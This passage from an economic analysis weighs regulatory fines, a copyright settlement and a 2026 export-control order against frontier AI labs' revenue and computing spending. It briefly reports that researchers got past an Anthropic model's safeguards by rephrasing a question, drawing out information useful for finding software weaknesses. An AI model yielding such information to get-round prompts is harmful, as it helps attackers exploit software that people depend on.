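Paying in instalments also made the settlement easier for Anthropic to afford. The $300 million due in October 2025 was about 20 days of revenue at the previous quarter's rate, while the $450 million paid in August 2026 was about three and a half days' worth. A company growing this fast gains a lot from paying late, and it would also gain if a regulator's fine took years to arrive, unless the fine rose with revenue.

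### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic announced the $13 billion funding round on 2 September 2025, a week after the two sides signed a term sheet. It raised another $30 billion in February 2026. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

Anthropic also signed much larger computing contracts. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and in November it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter, lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business and a reported contract with xAI at $1.25 billion a month. The copyright settlement would pay for about five weeks of the xAI contract. Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on computing in the first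 half of 2026 as it had a year earlier.

Anthropic kept releasing new models at short intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, four days after Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval. Opus 4.5 followed in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time.

This sequence cannot prove that the payment had no effect, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Demand for its models was growing so quickly that a modest slowdown would not show in the accounts. The settlement may have made it easier to raise money, since it replaced a possible liability of $72 billion with a known one of $1.5 billion. The experience of one lab during a boom is also weak evidence of how a lab with stagnant sales and impatient investors would react.

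The accounts do limit how much the settlement could have reduced Anthropic's computing. If all of the $300 million Anthropic paid in 2025 had come out of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent on research and training that year, the cut would have been about 7%. The $750 million it paid in 2026 equals a week of computing at the third-quarter rate. With billions in new investment coming in, Anthropic probably cut far less than that, if it cut anything. The payment was for past downloads, so, like F in the earlier example, it didn't depend on the size of the model Anthropic trained next.

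The settlement is more likely to affect how labs get their books than how large a model they train. At an assumed $30 to buy and scan each printed book, legal copies of the 482,460 works would have cost about $14 million, roughly a hundredth of the settlement. Anthropic had already begun buying and scanning printed books before it settled, so the settlement can't be the only cause of any change. But a lab that expects a similar lawsuit now has a strong reason to buy its books, and they cost too little to make it train a smaller model.

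### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

A larger, earlier case supports the same conclusion. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, now Meta, for breaking a 2012 privacy order by misleading users about who could see their data. The penalty, by far the largest privacy fine at the time, was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and 23% of its profit that year.

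Facebook's shares rose almost 6% the day after the company disclosed in April 2019 that it expected to pay $3 billion to $5 billion, though it reported strong earnings at the same time. They rose another 1.8% on 12 July, when the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission had approved the settlement. The July rise added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the $5 billion fine. Facebook's revenue grew 27% in 2019.

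The conduct rules attached to the penalty last for 20 years. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, and undergo regular outside assessments. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. Meta has an interest in quoting a high figure and would have spent some of the money anyway, but the rules have probably cost it more than the fine.

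No study appears to isolate the effect of the fine on Facebook's behaviour, which would be hard to do because the settlement imposed the fine and the rules together. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it left the company's advertising business and its incentives intact. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the new order, which Meta disputed. This evidence gives weak support to the idea that the $5 billion fine deterred much.

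The rules imposed on Facebook resemble the transparency laws more than the fine does, since they also require reviews, reports and outside checks. They applied to each product launch but did not limit how much Facebook could spend or build.

### Losing a model for nineteen days

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued Anthropic an export-control order, not a fine. The order came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went on sale, and led the company to switch them off. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban on access by foreigners covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

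The government worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that could help people find weaknesses in software. Another Fortune (2026) article cited media reports that traced the concern to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had got the information out of Fable 5 by rephrasing a question. The department lifted the order on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

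Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate of what the interruption cost. At its second-quarter revenue of about $127 million a day, losing 5% to 20% of sales for 19 days would have cost $120 million to $480 million. The lower end is more likely because customers had used the models for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. Subscribers were also due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, so Anthropic had little subscription revenue to lose for the first ten days. The interruption probably cost a fraction of the copyright settlement, but more than a hundred times the SB 53 maximum for one violation.

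Forecasts made at the time attributed most of the damage to the risk that the order would last. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, mainly because Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on older models. But it cut the chance of an IPO by late May 2027 from 88% to 78%, and lowered the pessimistic end of its valuation range from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the order ended, FutureSearch raised that figure back to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements. The IPO came in November, earlier than the central forecast.

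The shutdown also hurt customers. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the federal government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm from the loss of the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A business that depends so heavily on one model has a reason to find a second supplier, which could reduce Anthropic's sales long after the model returns.

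The order changed Anthropic's product within weeks, which the $1.5 billion settlement did not. FutureSearch notes that before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that the company said blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The order did not visibly slow Anthropic's investment, as its spending on computing was about three-quarters higher in the third quarter than in the second. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July.

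A longer or broader order could have cost Anthropic much more. Models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of its revenue, which is at least $147 million a day at the third-quarter rate. If an order had switched off all of those models and no customer had moved to an older one, Anthropic would have lost revenue equal to the copyright settlement in about ten days. The EU's power to order a model off its market could have a similar effect, but only on European sales.

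## The expected cost of noncompliance, law by law

The transparency laws have never cost a lab nearly as much as the copyright settlement or the export order. The table below lists each law's annual cost to a leading lab and its maximum fine, using the earlier estimates.

The table uses Anthropic's finances for comparison. Its third-quarter revenue annualises to about $68 billion, and its computing expense for the quarter, which Sacra puts at $9.863 billion, annualises to about $39 billion. For the cost of one training run, the table uses $2 billion, the midpoint of the $1 billion to $3 billion range. The last column is for a hypothetical firm with $500 million in revenue that releases one frontier model a year and writes its documents from scratch.

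| Cost | Amount for a leading lab | Share of yearly revenue | Share of yearly computing | Share of one training run | Share of revenue at a $500 million firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, added compliance cost | $0.4–2.3 million | 0.0006%–0.003% | 0.001%–0.006% | 0.02%–0.1% | 0.2%–0.8% |
| SB 53, maximum fine per violation | $1 million | 0.0015% | 0.0025% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act, added compliance cost and fee | $0.2–1.5 million | 0.0003%–0.002% | 0.0005%–0.004% | 0.01%–0.08% | 0.04%–0.3% |
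| RAISE Act, maximum fine for a repeat violation | $3 million | 0.004% | 0.008% | 0.15% | 0.6% |
| Illinois from 2028, added compliance cost and fee | $0.6–4.3 million | 0.0009%–0.006% | 0.002%–0.01% | 0.03%–0.2% | 0.1%–0.9% |
| EU AI Act, testing and documents | $13–130 million | 0.02%–0.2% | 0.03%–0.3% | 0.6%–6.5% | 0.3%–3.2% |
| EU AI Act, maximum fine | $1.5 billion | 2.2% | 3.8% | 75% | 3.5% |

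Illinois's maximum fines are the same as New York's. The EU compliance row covers eight models for the leading lab and ranges from The Future Society's estimate to ten times that. It shows the total cost, because nobody has separated what the Act adds from what labs would spend on testing anyway. The EU fine is 3% of Anthropic's projected 2026 revenue of about $50 billion, so it is only 2.2% of the higher annualised revenue figure.

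The EU's maximum fine is the only entry that exceeds 1% of a leading lab's annual computing spending. All three state laws together cost such a lab at most about 0.02% of that spending.

### A $1 million fine in minutes

Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes and spends $1 million on computing in about thirteen. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined run-rate revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion in July. Anthropic's share was probably between its second-quarter rate of $46 billion and its third-quarter rate of $68 billion, which leaves OpenAI with $32 billion to $54 billion. At that rate OpenAI earns $1 million in 10 to 16 minutes, compared with 40 minutes at its 2025 revenue. Meta takes less than three minutes and Alphabet about 78 seconds.

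Profit is a fairer test than revenue for a company that spends nearly everything it earns. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, which comes to about $2.5 billion, or $1 million every 52 minutes. That measure leaves out stock-based pay and donations, and under standard accounting rules Anthropic made an operating loss. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates free cash flow of around $3.45 billion for the first half of the year, a similar rate of $1 million every 75 minutes.

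### Expected penalties under three sets of assumptions

The next table uses the expected-penalty formula to calculate what a lab of Anthropic's size could expect to pay for breaking each law. It also includes the expected loss of sales from an EU order to withdraw a model.

| | Low | Middle | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 5% chance, 1 violation, $250,000 each: **$12,500** | 15% chance, 3 violations, $500,000 each: **$225,000** | 50% chance, 365 violations, full cap: **$183 million** |
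| RAISE Act | 5% chance, 1 violation, $250,000 each: **$12,500** | 15% chance, 3 violations, half the cap: **$525,000** | 50% chance, 365 violations, full caps: **$547 million** |
| EU fine | 1% chance of 0.1% of revenue: **$0.5 million** | 5% chance of 1% of revenue: **$25 million** | 50% chance of 3% of revenue: **$750 million** |
| EU withdrawal order | 0.1% chance, one model, 30 days: **$0.1 million** | 2% chance, one model, 90 days: **$5 million** | 20% chance, all models, one year: **$2 billion** |
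| Total | $0.6 million | $31 million | $3.5 billion |
| Share of a year's computing | 0.0015% | 0.08% | 9% |

The middle probability for the states, 15%, falls within the 6% to 21% estimated from California's record for a credible public allegation. The figure of three violations matches the number the Midas Project alleged against OpenAI in September. New York's probability may be higher because the state has a dedicated enforcement unit, but tripling it would add only about $1 million to the expected cost.

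The EU numbers rest on less evidence because the Commission has never fined a provider of a general-purpose model. The 1% in the middle case is based on fines under data protection law, which can reach 4% of revenue. The largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of Meta's revenue the year before. The withdrawal row again assumes that Anthropic makes 15% of its sales in the EU and would lose a tenth of those if it had to withdraw one model. The probabilities in that row are guesses.

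In the middle case, Anthropic's expected penalty is about as much as it spends on computing in seven hours. The EU fine makes up four-fifths of the total, and the two states' penalties together make up 2%.

The extreme case assumes several improbable events together. Courts in both states would count a year-long breach as 365 violations and impose the full fine for each, and the Commission would charge its maximum fine and ban every Anthropic model from Europe for a year. If a lab believed all of this, its expected penalty would be 33 days of computing, more than half of it from the European ban.

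### Break-even figures

Suppose a lab starts to notice a legal cost when it reaches 1% of a $10 billion computing budget, roughly what Anthropic spent in the third quarter. Reaching that $100 million would take 100 violations at SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, or 34 under the RAISE Act, which allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first. If each violation has only a 15% chance of leading to a fine, it would take 667 violations in California for the expected fines to reach $100 million. A large lab might produce a dozen or so documents a year under SB 53, so it could not reach that number by failing to file them.

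The same $100 million equals the expected cost of a 6.7% chance of the maximum EU fine for Anthropic, based on its projected 2026 revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the chance would have to be 72% for Anthropic and 26% for OpenAI. It would be under 2% for Meta and under 1% for Alphabet, whose fines depend on advertising revenue as well. Meta and Alphabet also have larger computing budgets, so $100 million matters less to them.

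### Flat caps, turnover-linked fines and market access

The break-even figures differ so much because the laws' fines scale differently as companies grow. SB 53's $1 million cap was 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and will be about 0.002% in 2026. A turnover-linked fine stays at 3% of turnover, and a compute-linked fine of the kind that California and New York dropped would have grown with training costs. California would have needed to raise its cap to about $11 million to keep pace with Anthropic's revenue growth since 2025.

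Flat caps make settlement easier because a lab and a prosecutor can both calculate them in advance, whereas the EU's formula leaves more to dispute.

The cost of an order keeping a model off the market has no cap, and it rises with the model's sales and the length of the order.

New York comes closest to this among the states. It bans unregistered developers, but a lab can end the ban for itself by filing a form and paying the fee.

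### What a lab would gain by breaking the law

A lab that refused to write anything SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires would save at most $0.4 million to $2.3 million in California and $48,000 to $300,000 of staff time in New York. With eight releases a year, it would miss one framework, eight transparency reports and four quarterly summaries. Those thirteen violations in each state carry maximum fines of $13 million in California and $37 million in New York. Refusing would save money only if the lab expected to pay less than 1% to 5% of that $50 million. It would be unwise to count on that, because anyone can see online that a framework is missing. The lab should therefore comply even if it cares only about money.

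A lab has a stronger financial incentive to commit a breach it can hide. Suppose it promises in its framework to test each model for dangerous abilities, then quietly skips the tests for one release. Internal and external evaluation of a model trained with 10^26 operations cost about $1.2 million together, by The Future Society's figures. The maximum combined fine in the two states for one violation is $2 million if it is the lab's first in New York and $4 million otherwise. The lab would therefore expect to save money by skipping the tests if it thinks the chance of a full fine in both states is below 60% for a first New York violation, or 30% for a later one. The 6% to 21% estimate applies to breaches that are already public, and nobody outside the lab may ever learn of this one, so the fine alone does not deter a lab from skipping the tests.

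Releasing a model sooner is worth still more. In the earlier illustration, each day that Anthropic holds a model back costs it $18 million. At that rate, releasing 80 minutes sooner is worth as much as SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, and releasing about five hours sooner is worth the $4 million maximum across the two states. In Europe alone, each day of delay costs $2.7 million, so the middle-case EU fine of $25 million equals about nine days of earlier release. A lab that could avoid a two-week wait there by breaking the rule would gain $38 million and, on these numbers, come out ahead even after paying the fine.

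Labs seldom face that choice, because they can draft the documents while they test the model. It arises when a test turns up something bad or is still unfinished in the week before a launch. Even then, SB 53 does not forbid releasing the model. The lab can publish the documents on time and summarise the results honestly, unless its own framework requires it to finish the tests first.

The comparison leaves out the cost of losing customers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions lost goodwill among AI users as a possible cost of breaking SB 53, in addition to the fine. Tully reports that Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. If a public finding that Anthropic had hidden a safety problem led ten of the smallest of these customers to leave, the company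 would lose as much revenue in a year as SB 53's maximum fine. No state has made such a finding, so no one has measured how customers react to one.

### Deterrence when compliance is cheap

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* is the source of the expected-penalty formula, which implies that authorities can deter an offence by raising either the probability of punishment or its severity.

Catching more offenders costs society more than raising fines, because it takes investigators and courts, while a larger fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Authorities should therefore keep fines high and spend less on detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, credit Becker with first showing that, if offenders are neutral towards risk, the optimal fine equals the offender's whole wealth. They assume for simplicity that imposing fines costs society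 nothing.

No legislature would apply that result literally to a late report, because courts make mistakes, companies break rules by accident, and judges require fines to be proportionate to the offence. The theory also gives a more moderate rule, under which the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so that the offender pays for the harm on average. If a lab skips a safeguard and thereby adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion accident, the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under SB 53, the expected harm is $1 million. If one such breach in ten leads to a fine, the fine should be $10 million, which is the maximum that California's legislators dropped. If the skipped safeguard adds a one-in-a-hundred chance, the fine should be $100 million.

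The economist George Stigler added in 1970 that penalties should keep rising with the seriousness of the offence, so that someone who has committed a small offence still has a reason not to commit a larger one. SB 53 ties the penalty to severity but caps it at $1 million per violation. A serious omission can already bring the full fine, so a lab that does something ten times worse within the same violation risks no additional fine.

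On this theory, the states' fines are too low for hidden breaches that could contribute to a disaster. Higher fines would improve compliance, but they would not make a lab train a smaller model. In Becker's examples the offence is itself the harm, so deterring one prevents the other. Under a transparency law the offence is failing to disclose something or to follow one's own framework, and training a more powerful model remains legal. If California raised its cap from $1 million to $1 billion, a sensible lab would spend its $2.3 million on compliance, comply fully and still train the model it had planned.

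Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that making drivers pay only for accidents they cause carelessly leads them to drive carefully but not to drive less, while making them pay for every accident also leads them to drive less. SB 53 and the RAISE Act work like the first rule, because a lab that complies pays no fine however much computing it uses. The EU Act mostly does too, but the Commission may also act on the risk a model poses, not just on the provider's conduct.

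### Researchers' time

Money may be the wrong measure of a transparency law's burden on a well-funded lab. Forlini quotes Anthropic's prospectus on its dependence on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", but people who know how to use that compute are also scarce. If complying with the law takes up the time of the best of them, the real cost to the lab could be many times their pay.

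The added hours are too few for this to make much difference under the state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act together add roughly 1,500 to 4,400 hours a year, and lawyers, security staff and human resources staff do much of that work. If researchers did half, they would spend at most 2,200 hours on it, or a little over one person's working year. For that time to be worth 1% of a $10 billion computing budget, the researcher's time would have to be worth about $90 million a year. Press reports in 2025 put Meta's offers to a few star researchers above $100 million, spread over several years, so a handful of people may come close to that figure, but a lab has good reason not to assign them to the paperwork.

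The objection is stronger in Europe. The upper EU estimate of $130 million a year would pay for about 265 researchers at the salary The Future Society used, and few labs could spare that many people without noticing. But some of them would be testing the models anyway, and specialists in biological weapons or network security do not usually design training runs. No lab has published how many research hours it spends on legal compliance, so the true number is not publicly known. OpenAI said that tighter test security had delayed its research, which suggests that safety work can slow a lab down, but it was describing its own response to a hack, not legal compliance.

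### Daily counting and court orders

If courts counted each day as a separate violation, a breach lasting a year could cost $365 million in California and nearly $1.1 billion in New York. Those penalties would equal 0.9% and 2.8%, respectively, of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing at the third-quarter rate.

New York's text gives this reading even less support than SB 53's does. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a daily penalty only for a missing or false disclosure statement, so a court would probably infer that the legislature deliberately left daily fines out of the larger penalties. If a lab nonetheless put the chance of daily counting in California at 1% and the chance of a fine at 15%, the year-long breach would add about $0.5 million to its expected penalty.

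A lab could also easily avoid penalties counted by the day. Writing a missing transparency report takes 25 to 75 added hours, or $7,500 to $45,000 at the rates used for SB 53. A lab facing $1 million a day would publish the report within the week and continue training its next model.

Court orders are a more serious concern because they can stop conduct that a fine would only make more expensive. SB 53 provides for them only to protect whistleblowers, not to hold back a model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a judge can grant an order on reasonable cause to believe that a lab retaliated, must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up, and cannot suspend the order while the lab appeals.

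Prosecutors would have to use other laws to do that, as California did against OpenAI. New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business. S. 8828 leaves existing remedies in place, so several violations of RAISE Act duties might support such a request. No court has yet considered that argument against an AI lab.

In the earlier illustration, an order that delayed a release by 30 days would cost Anthropic about $550 million, as much as 550 maximum fines under SB 53. Even a one-in-700 chance of such an order would add as much to the expected cost of breaking the two state laws as the middle-case fines in both states combined. So the objection is right that these orders are a larger risk than fines. But a lab that follows its framework and publishes its reports leaves a prosecutor much less conduct to ask a court to stop,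 and it can avoid most of this risk for the same few million dollars.

### Firms near the threshold

Fixed costs take up the largest share of revenue at the smallest firms a law covers. Based on the compliance rows in the first table, the firm with $500 million in revenue would pay a total of $3 million to $26 million a year under all four laws, or 0.6% to 5.2% of its revenue. The leading lab would pay 0.02% to 0.2%, so the smaller firm's share would be 25 to 30 times as large.

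At Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%, the smaller firm would make $75 million a year. The three state laws would cost it 2% to 13% of that, and with the EU's rules the total could reach 35%. A firm that had to give up a third of its profit might well delay a new model, release it outside Europe first, or sell itself to a larger company. If it broke the EU rules, it would also face a fine of up to 3.5% of its revenue.

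These figures probably overstate the difficulty. The upper EU estimate is ten times The Future Society's, and the AI Office may accept simpler tests from a small provider. A growing firm also leaves this range quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, so it had the finances of a threshold firm for only a few months. Under the state laws' $500 million revenue test, one more dollar of revenue can add up to $10 million in yearly costs. But the firm in the example could cover that with seven weeks of profit, and it would lose far more by holding down its sales to stay under the threshold.

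The objection is correct about who bears the burden, and the burden could affect the plans of a firm of that size. It is less clear whether any such firm exists. Most companies known to train models above 10^26 operations are very large or belong to a very large company. New York's office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, which should show during 2027 whether any smaller companies are among them.
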